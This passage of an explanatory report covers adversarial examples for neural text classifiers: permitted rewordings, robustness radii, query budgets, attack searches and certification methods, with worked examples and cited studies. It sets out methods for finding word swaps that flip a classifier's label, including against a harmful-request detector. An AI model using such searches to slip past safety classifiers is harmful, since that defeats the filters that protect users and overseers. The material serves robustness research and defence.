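# Local robustness regions of neural text classifiers and the query cost of finding adversarial examples

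## Text classifiers, permitted rewordings and adversarial examples

A text classifier sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, favourable and unfavourable film reviews, or propaganda and ordinary reporting. A neural text classifier does this with a network trained on labelled examples. It can label a text correctly and then mislabel a near-copy in which someone has swapped a word or two for synonyms. Local robustness is the degree to which the correct label on a particular text survives such changes. The rewordings that keep the correct label make up a robustness region around the text, and an attacker has to find a rewording outside it, usually by submitting candidates and observing the classifier's outputs. A larger region may make this search longer, depending on how its size is measured and how much the outputs reveal.

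Most of the measurements date from before 2025 and used either LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text word by word, or BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that others adapt to particular classification tasks. Newer models have the same weakness. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested "decision models", which take instructions and answer options along with the text and return a choice, a probability or a score. The team edited the wording and, in some tasks, sensor readings to mislead one of these models, Jev, and overturned 69.7% of its correct decisions. The figure fell to 36.6% when they counted only edits after which two other language models still recovered the right answer. On that stricter count, the same edits, with no further tuning, overturned between 12.5% and 22.5% of the correct decisions of five other models.

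### Scores, label and margin

A classifier f takes a text S and returns one number for each class. These numbers are the scores, and many classifiers scale them so that they add up to 1 and read as degrees of confidence. The label is the class with the highest score. With only two classes it comes to the same thing to set a threshold, typically 0.5, on the score of one of them. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, define the margin between the correct class y and any other class as the difference between their scores. The rival that matters is the closest one, which gives

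margin(S) = f(S)_y − (highest score among the other classes).

A positive margin means a correct label, and its size is the amount by which the scores must shift before the label flips.

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) reports an attack on a news sentence that begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and goes on to call the Trump administration firm towards Russia. Human annotators had marked the sentence as propaganda, and a bidirectional LSTM classified it the same way with 94.76% confidence. An attack program tried 26 rewordings and arrived at one that changed only the first word, from "Despite" to "Given". The classifier then labelled this version "no propaganda" with 54.65% confidence, so the margin fell from 89.5 percentage points to −9.3.

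The reworded sentence is an adversarial example. A neighbour is any text that permitted changes to the original can produce, and an adversarial example is a neighbour that the classifier labels wrongly although it labelled the original correctly. This definition assumes that the original's correct label still fits the new wording, which may not be true. Some adversarial examples take more than one swap. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) reports that three word swaps changed an LSTM's label for a film review, with "contrived situations" becoming "engineered circumstances" and "totally" becoming "fully".

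### Why text has no invisible noise

The idea of adversarial examples came to text from image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described inputs with small, deliberately worst-case perturbations that networks misclassify with high confidence. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can shift every one of them by an amount too slight to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an altered picture of a panda that looks identical to the original but that the network classifies differently.

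Words cannot be changed in such small steps. There is no intermediate step between "Despite" and "Given", and a reader comparing the two versions sees the difference at once. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that text has no equivalent of imperceptible noise.

Some edits change a text's character codes without visibly changing the text. *Data interference* (2025) discusses homoglyphs, characters that look the same but have different codes, such as a Latin and a Cyrillic "A". Other characters are invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of 235 control and formatting codes, of which 130 stayed invisible in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, though some might show up in other software. An attacker who changes the wording makes visible changes, and somebody must decide which of those changes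 to permit.

### The perturbation space

For word substitution, lists define which rewordings are permitted. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) mark certain positions in a text as changeable and give each one a list of candidate words that includes the original. The perturbation space is the set of all texts made by picking one candidate at each changeable position.

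Most lists of permitted substitutes are built from an embedding, which represents each word as a point in a space where words with similar uses lie close together. *S-GBT* (2026) takes the k nearest words to the original. Jin and colleagues took up to 50, required a minimum similarity, and kept only words of the same part of speech. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues started from the eight nearest words in an embedding that pushes antonyms apart, and used a language model to screen out nonsense. They also based each list on the original text. In an earlier attack that they built on, each swap changed the lists for the remaining words, which made it hard to tell which texts were permitted.

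These choices strongly affect how often an attack succeeds. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran the same simple search against the same BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, changing only the source of substitutes and the accompanying filters. The search succeeded on 39.5% of the reviews with substitutes from a word embedding and on 93.2% with substitutes from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks meanings into basic units. A claim that a classifier is robust, or that an attack is strong, therefore means little unless the reader knows which rewordings were permitted.

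Counting the neighbours is simple when every list has the same length. If a text has W changeable words with T substitutes each, every position offers T + 1 options, the original word among them. That makes (T + 1)^W combinations, and leaving out the unchanged text gives

(T + 1)^W − 1 neighbours.

For example, a short favourable review could read "The plot is slow, but the acting feels honest and the ending works beautifully." The small grammatical words stay fixed, and eight words may change: plot, slow, acting, feels, honest, ending, works and beautifully. Each has five substitutes, the number Yang and colleagues kept per position. The substitutes for "slow" might be sluggish, leisurely, unhurried, gradual and plodding. The number of neighbours with exactly r changes is the number of ways to choose r of the eight words, multiplied by 5^r.

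| Words changed | Ways to choose the words | Wordings for each choice | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| 2 | 28 | 25 | 700 |
| 3 | 56 | 125 | 7,000 |
| 4 | 70 | 625 | 43,750 |
| 5 | 56 | 3,125 | 175,000 |
| 6 | 28 | 15,625 | 437,500 |
| 7 | 8 | 78,125 | 625,000 |
| 8 | 1 | 390,625 | 390,625 |
| All | | | 1,679,615 |

Most of the neighbours are far from the original text. About 87% have six or more changes, while only 7,740, less than half a per cent of the total, have three or fewer.

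A computer can still check 1.7 million texts, but with five substitutes for every word, a 20-word review would have about 4 × 10^15 neighbours. A 215-word review, the average length in the widely used IMDB collection of film reviews, would have about 10^167. In practice, many words have no acceptable substitute, but Jia and colleagues still counted a median of 10^31 possible perturbations per IMDB review and a maximum of 10^271. Checking all the perturbations of the median review at a million texts a second would take about 3 × 10^17 years.

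### Three ways to measure distance

The table sorts neighbours by their Hamming distance from the original, which is the number of words that differ. Hamming distance suits substitution because swapping words leaves the length of a text unchanged. It counts every swap as one, whether "slow" becomes "sluggish" or "gradual".

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. It suits typing errors and disguised spellings. Writing "ca||" for "call", an example from Przybyła and colleagues, takes two edits, whereas changing "Despite" to "Given" takes six, although each changes a single word. *AdaptDel* (2025) defines edit distance for any chosen subset of deletion, insertion and substitution, which covers both Levenshtein distance, which allows all three, and Hamming distance, which allows only substitutions.

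A third measure compares the embeddings of two texts. It varies continuously, so methods designed for images also work on text, and a researcher can test whether the label stays the same throughout a ball of a given radius around the original. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, object that a vocabulary is finite while the ball contains infinitely many points, almost none of which correspond to a word. A classifier that is correct throughout the ball is correct on every real text inside it, but it can also be correct on all those texts and still make an error at a point that corresponds to no text. Distance between embeddings is also an unreliable measure of difference in meaning, since "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences and often have similar embeddings.

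*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) relates such radii to actual edits for a small test classifier, measuring distance as the largest difference in any one coordinate between two word embeddings. A radius of 0.0001 was well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing, while a radius of 0.005 overlapped with the distances between synonyms. However, a radius in embedding space does not translate into a number of words, because the ball lets every word in the text move slightly at once, while a swap moves one word a long way.

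### Queries, budgets and success rates

A query is one submission of a text to the classifier. What comes back divides attacks into two kinds. In a score-based attack the attacker receives the score of every class; Jin and colleagues worked this way, with the network's design, parameters and training data all hidden. In a label-only attack, also known as a hard-label attack, the attacker receives nothing but the predicted class. Suppose that a swap lowers the score for "propaganda" from 95% to 70%. With scores, the attacker learns that the word matters and builds on the change. With labels alone, the answer is "propaganda" before and after, and the query seems to have achieved nothing. (An attacker who holds the network itself can compute which words matter directly from its parameters.)

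The query budget is the largest number of queries an attacker may make for one input. Przybyła and colleagues set no budget in their benchmark and recorded the number of queries instead, because online services differ widely in how many submissions they allow. They add that an attacker who knows the training data can train a substitute classifier and query that without limit. Query counts therefore measure the difficulty of an attack only when the attacker has to rely on the real classifier.

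In this report, the attack success rate is the fraction of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Lan and colleagues also count only inputs that the model first answered correctly, but the formula in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by the whole test set. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues, for example, BERT labelled 86.0% of short film reviews correctly before the attack and 11.5% after it. The attack therefore changed BERT's label from correct to incorrect for 74.5% of all the reviews, which is a success rate of 86.6% when only the reviews it first labelled correctly are counted.

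An attack's success rate should be reported with its budget. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) warns that models can look misleadingly robust when attack budgets are small. It let word-swap attacks run for up to 512 editing steps and counted each failure as 512 when calculating the average. This average understates the steps required whenever attacks fail, because those attacks would have needed an unknown number of further steps. Comparisons between attacks should likewise include query counts. The genetic search in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) greatly reduced the accuracy of three older classifiers, but needed nearly twice as many queries as one rival method and six to eight times as many as another.

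### Distance, number and cost

A classifier's robustness on a text can mean how far away the nearest error is, how many of the text's neighbours are errors, or how many queries it takes to find an error. Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish finding any adversarial example from finding the one with the fewest changes, proving that none exists, and counting them all.

The answers can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose classifiers A and B both label the eight-word review correctly. A mislabels exactly one of the review's 1,679,615 neighbours, which is a single swap away. B is correct on all 740 neighbours with one or two changes but mislabels a fifth of the rest, scattered at random. An attacker who tries neighbours with the fewest changes first finds A's error within 40 queries, but uses 740 queries on B before reaching the first text that could succeed. An attacker who draws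 neighbours at random from the whole space needs about five queries on average to find an error in B, and about 840,000 to find the one in A. However, these random neighbours typically change six or seven of the eight words, which may be more than the purpose allows.

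## The robustness radius: distance to the nearest misclassified neighbour

The robustness radius is the largest number of changes within which a classifier labels every neighbour correctly. On the eight-word review, classifier A's nearest error is one swap away, so its radius is 0. Classifier B's nearest error is three swaps away, so its radius is 2.

Yang and colleagues write Ω_r(S) for the set of all texts that differ from S in at most r words, each replaced from its own list. The radius is then

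R(S) = the largest r for which f labels every text in Ω_r(S) correctly.

The radius is specific to one text, one classifier and one set of substitute lists. Adding a substitute, such as a sixth for "slow", can lower the radius but cannot raise it unless it makes a fixed word changeable. If the classifier is right on all 1,679,615 neighbours, the radius is 8, the number of words that may change. Some authors count one higher. *TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023), for example, defines the radius as the smallest number of changes that flips the label, which would be 3 for B.

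La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, measure the radius in embedding distance instead. They represent the text as a sequence of word vectors and let the vectors at chosen positions move up to a distance ε in any direction, keeping the others fixed. The maximal safe radius is the largest ε for which no such move changes the predicted class. To compare embeddings of different sizes, they divide the radius by the embedding's diameter, the greatest distance between any two of its points. If the normalised radius for a single position is above 1, replacing that word with any other in the vocabulary cannot change the label.

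### An error where there is no word

The two radii can differ greatly. Suppose the word closest to "slow" in the embedding is "sluggish", 0.20 away, and the classifier switches to "unfavourable" at a vector only 0.05 from "slow", in a direction where no word lies. The embedding radius at this position is then less than 0.05, but no typed word produces that vector. The classifier may still be right on every neighbour of the review, in which case its radius in words is as large as possible.

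The two radii can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the label stays the same within a distance of 0.50 from "slow", but flips at "plodding", a listed substitute at distance 0.60. The embedding radius is then ten times as large as in the first case, but the radius in words is 0.

A region in the embedding may also contain texts that should have a different label. *NLP Verification* (2024) considers a classifier that must recognise when a user is asking whether the other party is human. Suppose someone proves that the label is constant throughout a region around one such question. If the embedding wrongly places an unrelated sentence in that region, the proof guarantees that the classifier mislabels it. Such sentences are hard to find because there is no way to invert the embedding to recover the sentences in a region.

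### Upper and lower bounds

Finding either radius exactly usually takes too much computation, so researchers bound it from above and below. An adversarial example with k changes shows that the radius is at most k − 1. A proof that no neighbour with up to r changes is misclassified shows that it is at least r. For example, if there is an adversarial example with five changes and a proof that none exists with two or fewer, the radius is 2, 3 or 4.

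An upper bound takes much less work to establish than a lower bound. It needs only one misclassified text, which anyone can confirm with a single query, while a lower bound requires showing that every text in a set is classified correctly. A failed attack establishes neither bound, because it may have missed an existing error. A failed proof also establishes neither if the proof method is approximate.

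Yang and colleagues give the computational complexity of the four problems that they distinguish.

| Problem | What a solution gives | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Find any adversarial example | An upper bound on the radius | In NP |
| Find the one with the fewest changes | The radius itself | NP-hard |
| Prove that there is none in a given set | A lower bound on the radius | In coNP |
| Count them all | The number of errors, near and far | #P-hard |

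A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, as it is here by running the classifier on the proposed text and comparing the labels. A problem is in coNP if a "no" answer is quick to check in the same way. For example, a single counterexample refutes the claim that a set is safe, but there may be no short way to confirm the claim. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in NP, and most computer scientists expect that no method solves all their cases in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, which can be hard even when finding one is easy. These classifications are for the worst case, with no restriction on the task or the network.

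The third problem becomes easier once the number of changes is fixed. Let m be the number of changeable positions and v the largest number of options at any of them, counting the original word. To produce any text with at most r changes, choose r positions and then one option at each, keeping the original word wherever nothing is to change. Hence

number of texts in Ω_r(S) ≤ C(m, r) · v^r ≤ (mv)^r,

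where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r positions out of m. One run of the classifier takes polynomial time, so testing every text takes at most (mv)^r times a polynomial. With r fixed, that is itself a polynomial, which proves the claim. For the eight-word review and two changes, the bound is 28 × 36 = 1,008. The true number is 741 with the original included, because the formula counts texts with fewer than two changes several times over.

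The proof depends on words being discrete, so it does not apply to a ball of vectors, which contains infinitely many points. It is practical only for small r, because r is the exponent. With five substitutes for every word, a 215-word film review has 1,075 neighbours with one change, about 575,000 with two, 204 million with three and 54 billion with four. If r can grow with the length of the text, the number of neighbours is exponential again.

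### A search for the nearest error

To get good upper bounds, Yang and colleagues designed an attack that looks for adversarial examples with few changes. An exact version would go through the changeable positions one after another and keep every combination of substitutes so far. It would be certain to find the best example, but the collection would multiply in size at every step. Their "pseudo-dynamic programming" keeps only the K most promising texts:

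1. Start with the original text alone and mark all positions as open.
2. From the current collection, keep the K texts to which the classifier gives the lowest score for the correct class.
3. Look ahead. At each open position, try the substitutes in texts drawn from those K, with the more promising texts more likely to be drawn, and note how low the correct class's score can go. Choose the position where it goes lowest.
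4. Combine each kept text with every option at that position, including the word already there, and close the position.
5. If a text in the new collection has the wrong label and no more than a set percentage of its words changed, return the best such text. Otherwise go back to step 2, and give up when no position is open.

After t rounds, each candidate text differs from the original by at most t changes, so an adversarial example found early is also close to the original. The look-ahead is meant to find one in fewer rounds.

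On the eight-word review with K = 2, the first round tries 8 × 5 = 40 texts. The second tries up to 2 × 7 × 5 = 70, the third up to 60, and so on down to 10 in the eighth, for a total of at most 320 texts out of 1,679,615. However, the search isn't guaranteed to find an example with the fewest possible changes. Suppose that changing "honest" or "works" alone hardly moves the score, while changing both flips the label. If swaps of "beautifully" lower the score more, the search drops both single changes after the first round and may then return an example with three or four changes although one with two exists.

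Yang and colleagues compared this search with the greedy attack of Jin and colleagues and with a particle-swarm method, which moves a population of candidate texts towards the best ones found so far. All three used the same lists of substitutes, and an example counted as a success only if it changed less than a quarter of the words. On 1,000 IMDB reviews that BERT had labelled correctly, the new search succeeded on 89.9%, the swarm on 87.1% and the greedy attack on 71.4%. The new search's successful examples changed 4.52 words on average.

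The attacks differed more in distance than in success rate. The greedy attack changed 8.5% of the words in its successful examples, against 2.9% for the new search. On 498 of the 1,000 reviews, the new search found an example with fewer changes than either of the other attacks did, and neither ever found one with fewer changes than the new search. On short film reviews of about 20 words, it made fewer changes than both on only 30 of the 621 reviews whose classification it changed, probably because a short text leaves little room for unnecessary changes. A radius estimated from an ordinary attack on a long text may therefore be much too large.

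### Certification by enumeration

To find the lower bound, Yang and colleagues tried every neighbour up to a given number of changes on 200 randomly chosen test texts for each task. Besides the two sets of film reviews, they used pairs of sentences, where the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They changed only the second sentence, which averages eight words. The table gives the percentage of texts on which no permitted rewording produced an error.

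| Texts | Classifier | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 4 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | BERT | 87.3 | 74.1 | 61.5 | not reported |
| IMDB reviews | LSTM | 84.4 | 68.0 | 54.5 | not reported |
| Short film reviews | BERT | 80.0 | 60.0 | 43.5 | 32.5 |
| Short film reviews | LSTM | 64.0 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.0 |
| Sentence pairs | BERT | 28.6 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Sentence pairs | LSTM | 43.1 | 23.1 | 17.5 | 15.4 |

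These results are exact, and the list of tested texts is a proof that others can check. Such checks are useful because a bug may cause a program to report no adversarial examples when some exist.

On IMDB, one swap was enough to change BERT's label for 12.7% of the reviews, which means a radius of 0. Another 13.2% first failed at two swaps and 12.6% at three. The remaining 61.5% have a radius of at least 3, so no combination of three listed swaps could have changed their label. BERT was still vulnerable on about nine reviews in ten when the attack could change up to a quarter of the words.

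Text length affects the radius more than the choice of classifier does here. No three word swaps could change BERT's prediction on 61.5% of the long reviews, but this was true of only 7.6% of the sentence pairs, where three words can be over a third of the sentence. Higher accuracy evidently does not guarantee a larger radius. BERT was the more accurate classifier on all three tasks (90.5% against 84.4% on the sentence pairs), yet its radii were larger only on the two kinds of review and were smaller on the sentence pairs.

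Certification time rose steeply with the number of words changed. For BERT on IMDB, certifying a review took an average of 3.1 seconds for one change, 247 seconds for two and 6,448 seconds (about an hour and three quarters) for three. Yang and colleagues reported no results for four changes because of the time required. The time grew 79-fold and then 26-fold, more slowly than the number of neighbours would for a 215-word review with five substitutes at every position, which would grow 535-fold and then 355-fold. Many words have no acceptable substitute. The averages also cover only the reviews that passed, and a review with fewer neighbours has fewer chances to fail.

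When there was an error, the same program found it quickly, because it could stop at the first one. With three changes, this took 8 seconds on average, about 1/800 of the time needed to prove that no error existed. If the network's parameters are available, a program can test the most sensitive positions first. This finds errors sooner but doesn't save time on a text that has none, because every neighbour still needs testing.

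### Bounding the embedding radius

Enumeration is impossible in a continuous space, so La Malfa and colleagues used two tools to study the embedding radius. They applied these tools to LSTMs and to convolutional networks, which process a text through small windows of neighbouring words.

The upper bound comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The root of the tree is the original text, each node on the first level stands for changing one particular word, and each node below it adds another word to the set. The search repeatedly picks the leaf v with the highest value of

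Q(v)/N(v) + α · √(2 ln N(parent of v) / N(v)).

Here N counts visits to a node, and Q records how far replacements there have lowered the classifier's confidence. The first term favours words whose replacement has already lowered confidence, while the second favours nodes that the search has rarely visited. La Malfa and colleagues set α, which balances the two terms, to 0.5. At the chosen leaf, the search adds a child for each further word, tries 1,000 replacements at each child, saves any that change the label, and passes the result up to the root. La Malfa and colleagues scored a node by the largest fall in confidence because an average over so many replacements can hide one that changes the label.

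The replacements were words near the original in the embedding, up to 1,000 or 10,000 for each position, and did not have to be synonyms. A filter removed those with an unsuitable part of speech. In a report that Dell was leaving the low end of China's consumer PC market, replacing "China" with "U.S." changed the predicted label from science and technology to world news. This is a real error because the topic is still technology, but a search limited to synonyms would have missed it.

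Existing verifiers for the two kinds of network calculate limits on what each layer can output when the input vectors move by up to ε. The lower bound is the largest ε at which these limits guarantee that the correct class still scores highest.

The two bounds were far apart. On 100 short sentences from film reviews, with the widely used GloVe embedding in 50 dimensions and one word changing at a time, the proven radius averaged 0.007 of the diameter and the upper bound 0.646. Most of this ninety-fold gap arises because La Malfa and colleagues entered the full diameter as the upper bound wherever the search found no swap that changed the label. The search found such a swap for 37.4% of the words, so the other 62.6% account for 0.626 of the 0.646. This implies an average distance of only about 0.05 for the words where the search succeeded. The same calculation gives roughly 0.04 to 0.06 for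 nearly all the other combinations of texts and embeddings. An average upper bound close to 1 therefore mainly reflects failed searches and gives little information about where the errors are.

Better tools would narrow the gap but might not close it. The tree search tries only real words, while the verifier has to cover every point between them. If the closest point that flips the label doesn't correspond to a word, as with "slow" above, the upper bound cannot reach the true radius no matter how long the search runs.

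Some of the lower bounds were still strong. For certain IMDB reviews and a convolutional network with a very small embedding, the proven radius at some positions exceeded the diameter, so no replacement word in the vocabulary could change the label. On the short film-review sentences, increasing the embedding from 5 to 100 dimensions reduced the average proven radius from 0.278 of the diameter to 0.002, while accuracy rose from 75.0% to 81.8%. The radius also shrank when more words were allowed to move. For news reports with the 50-dimensional GloVe embedding, the radius, not divided by the diameter, was 0.040 with one word moving, 0.020 with two and 0.013 with three, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of words.

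### Narrowing both bounds in words

In Hamming distance, the two bounds concern the same finite set of texts, so they can meet. Sun and Ruan built TextVerifier to alternately raise the lower bound and reduce the upper one. It first tests every neighbour with one change. If any of them has the wrong label, the distance to the nearest error is 1 and the search ends. If none does, the nearest error is more than one change away, and the program uses the scores it has just collected to look for an upper bound. It ranks the swaps by how much each lowered the correct class's score and adds them one at a time until the label flips. Then it restores original words, least important first, for as long as the label stays wrong. The result is an adversarial example with few unnecessary changes. The program then tests all neighbours with two changes, then three, and so on.

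TextVerifier gives valid lower and upper bounds on the distance to the nearest misclassified neighbour whenever the user stops it. For one Yelp review and a convolutional network, the bounds were 1 and 9 after the first round. By the third round both were 3, which means a radius of 2 as defined here. TextVerifier needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on BERT without any analysis of the layers.

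With BERT, the adversarial examples from the first round changed an average of 1.57 words in short film reviews and 4.50 in IMDB reviews, compared with 3.15 and 15.55 for the attack of Jin and colleagues. Many of the misclassified neighbours were very close to the original text. For example, replacing "joyful" with "happier" in "An hour and a half of joyful solo performance" changed BERT's classification from positive to negative. In a test with 1,000 sentences, BERT labelled almost 900 correctly, and the bounds had met for more than 850 by the end of the second round.

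The program converges quickly partly because the texts are short. Sun and Ruan limited IMDB reviews to 50 words and synonym lists to 20 per word, because long sentences with many candidates slow the program down. Their average of 4.50 changes is close to Yang and colleagues' 4.52 only by coincidence, since Yang and colleagues used full reviews and five substitutes per word.

### Measurements on newer models

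Most later work bounds the radius from one side only. Transformers, which include BERT and most current language models, are hard to verify because every layer multiplies pairs of varying quantities. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) presented the first method for proving an embedding radius for them. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) used that method as their baseline and tightened its estimates of those products. They tested both methods on transformers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model, allowing only one word's vector to vary. For each text, they searched for the largest provable radius by trying a value, then a higher one if the proof succeeded or a lower one if it failed.

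The two methods gave similar results for one-layer models. With six layers, the new method proved radii up to 3.6 times as large, and with TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times. The true radii were the same for both methods because the classifiers and texts were the same. A proven lower bound therefore depends on the verifier as well as the classifier, and a deep model with a small proven radius may only be hard to analyse. The new method was also slower. On film-review sentences with the six-layer model, the average time rose from 11 seconds to 974. Liu and colleagues concede that a ball around a word's vector may contain few meaningful words, which limits what their radii imply for text.

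Upper bounds are easier to get for newer models, but not all of them are sound. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) attacked an LSTM, BERT and a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with extra training on adversarial examples. The attack succeeded on 97% of texts, and at least a third of the 6,503 successful examples changed just one word. If the original labels were still correct after those one-word changes, the radius would be 0 for all of those texts. However, the substitutes came from a language model that fills in blanks with whatever fits the context, including antonyms, and the attack could also delete words. Human judges examined a sample, nearly all of it from attacks on RoBERTa, and found that 7% of the texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.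 A text whose meaning has changed may deserve its new label, in which case it gives no upper bound.

For classifiers built on large language models, the available figures are lower bounds from smoothing, a technique that averages a classifier's answers over many randomly altered copies of the text. *CluCERT* (2025) derives such a bound for word substitutions. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied smoothing to a GPT-4o-based detector of harmful requests and certified an average radius of 2.02 tokens (words or parts of words). The guarantee applies to the averaged detector, not to GPT-4o's individual answers, but it covers replacement by any token, whereas the radii of Yang and colleagues cover only five listed substitutes per word.

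## Proving a region safe without checking every neighbour

A certificate is a proof, either exact or with a stated confidence, that a classifier mislabels no neighbour in a given set. Checking every neighbour individually becomes impractical beyond about three word changes in a long text. Other methods can certify much larger sets because they calculate with all the neighbours at once. However, some of these faster methods fail to certify some safe texts, and others certify only a modified version of the classifier.

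### Adding up word weights

One kind of classifier has neither drawback. It gives every word a fixed weight, positive for words typical of favourable reviews and negative for words typical of unfavourable ones, and adds up the weights of the words in the text. That sum plus a constant is the margin by which "favourable" beats "unfavourable". Swapping a word changes the margin by the difference between the two words' weights, whatever the other words are. The worst neighbour is therefore the text with the lowest-weighted option at every position.

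Finding it takes W × T look-ups for W changeable words with T substitutes each, whereas enumeration requires testing (T + 1)^W texts. For the eight-word review, that is 40 look-ups instead of about 1.7 million texts. Suppose the review has a margin of 2.3 and the worst substitute for each word lowers the margin by the following amounts.

| honest | beautifully | slow | works | acting | ending | plot | feels |
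|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Changing all eight words lowers the margin by 2.8, to −0.5, so the perturbation space contains an adversarial example. The same figures give an exact radius of 4, because the four largest falls add up to 2.2, which is too little to flip the label, while the five largest add up to 2.4, which is enough. Enumeration would have to test 51,490 neighbours to establish that four changes are safe. With more than two classes, the calculation has to be done separately for each rival class, because the worst choice of words may differ between rivals.

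Neural networks do not add up words in this way. Replacing "works" may hardly matter while "honest" is still in the review, but may flip the label once "honest" has been replaced too. So the worst replacement at one position depends on the replacements at all the others.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation still treats each position separately, but it is not exact. For every number the network computes, it finds a lower and an upper limit that hold for all the neighbours. The technique comes from image recognition. Two 2019 papers extended it to text, one by Jia and colleagues and the other, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues.

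The calculation follows the text through the network:

1. At each position, take the word vectors of all the permitted options. For each coordinate, record the lowest and highest value among them. These limits form a box that contains every option.
2. Where a layer computes a weighted sum, find its lower limit by multiplying positive weights by the lower limits of their inputs and negative weights by the upper limits. Do the reverse for the upper limit.
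3. Where the network replaces negative values with zero, an operation known as ReLU, apply it to both limits.
4. At the output, check the lower limit of the margin. If it is above zero, no combination of permitted words can flip the label.

A very small network shows how this works and how it can fail. Only the word "slow" may change, each option has a vector with two coordinates x₁ and x₂, and the network computes

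h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), margin = h₁ − h₂.

| Option | (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (2, 3) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| leisurely | (3, 4) | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| plodding | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If "leisurely" is the only substitute, x₁ lies between 2 and 3 and x₂ between 3 and 4. This puts h₁ between 4 and 6 and h₂ between 0 and 2. The margin is therefore at least 4 − 2 = 2, which proves the label safe. The true minimum is 3, so this bound is 1 too low.

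With "plodding" added, x₁ ranges from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 1 to 4, so h₁ lies between 1 and 6 and h₂ between 0 and 3. The lower limit of the margin is then 1 − 3 = −2, so the proof fails even though the network labels all three versions correctly.

The calculation pairs the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which cannot occur together. h₁ = 1 requires the point (1, 1), while h₂ = 3 requires (1, 4), where h₁ is 4. The true margin is at least 1 everywhere in the box, even at points that correspond to no word. The limits are too wide because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on the same word. In a deeper network, each layer starts from limits that are already too wide and loses more of these dependencies.

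The advantage is speed. Every position has its own box, so one calculation covers all combinations of substitutes and takes about as long as running the network twice. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 IMDB reviews in 5 seconds, while a genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours. The table gives their results for a convolutional network after three kinds of training. The true percentage of reviews for which the network classifies every neighbour correctly lies between the values in the last two columns.

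| Training | Certified (%) | Still correct after the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| With randomly reworded copies added | 0.3 | 35.2 |
| With the interval limits as part of the training objective | 74.2 | 75.0 |

For the network trained on reworded copies, the two methods together show only that it is robust on somewhere between almost none and a third of the reviews. Training with the limits nearly closes this gap because it favours networks for which the limits are tight, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. The share of reviews that can be certified also depends on the word vectors, because a box fits some groups of vectors much better than others. When the team used standard vectors without an extra trained layer to rearrange them, it could certify no more than 52.2% of its development reviews.

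For an LSTM with the same training, the certified figure was 63.0%. Jia and colleagues suggest that errors in the limits grow over the LSTM's long chain of computations, one step per word. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, note that the limits can loosen exponentially with depth, which makes the method a poor fit for transformers.

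The boxes are also larger than necessary when an attacker may change only a few words, because they let every word change at once. Huang and colleagues use a different shape for up to δ changes. They represent the original text and every text with one change as points in the space of word or character vectors, then move each one-change point directly away from the original to δ times its distance. Any text with δ changes is the average of δ of these stretched points, so it lies inside the shape that has them as corners. In their example, the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." may contain up to three typing errors, each replacing a character with one nearby on the keyboard. The interval calculation covers all 2,951 variants in about two runs of the network.

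Verifiers for transformers are designed to keep some of the connections that were lost. DeepT, from 2021, uses zonotopes, shapes that describe several quantities in terms of the same underlying variables, so that shared terms can cancel. In the small network above, a zonotope with the usual straight-line approximation of ReLU raises the lower limit of the margin from −2 to −0.2. This is much closer to the true minimum of 1, but it is still negative, so it does not prove the label safe. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) lists DeepT among the methods that don't work on networks with too many layers or layers that are too large.

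### Limiting the effect of one edit

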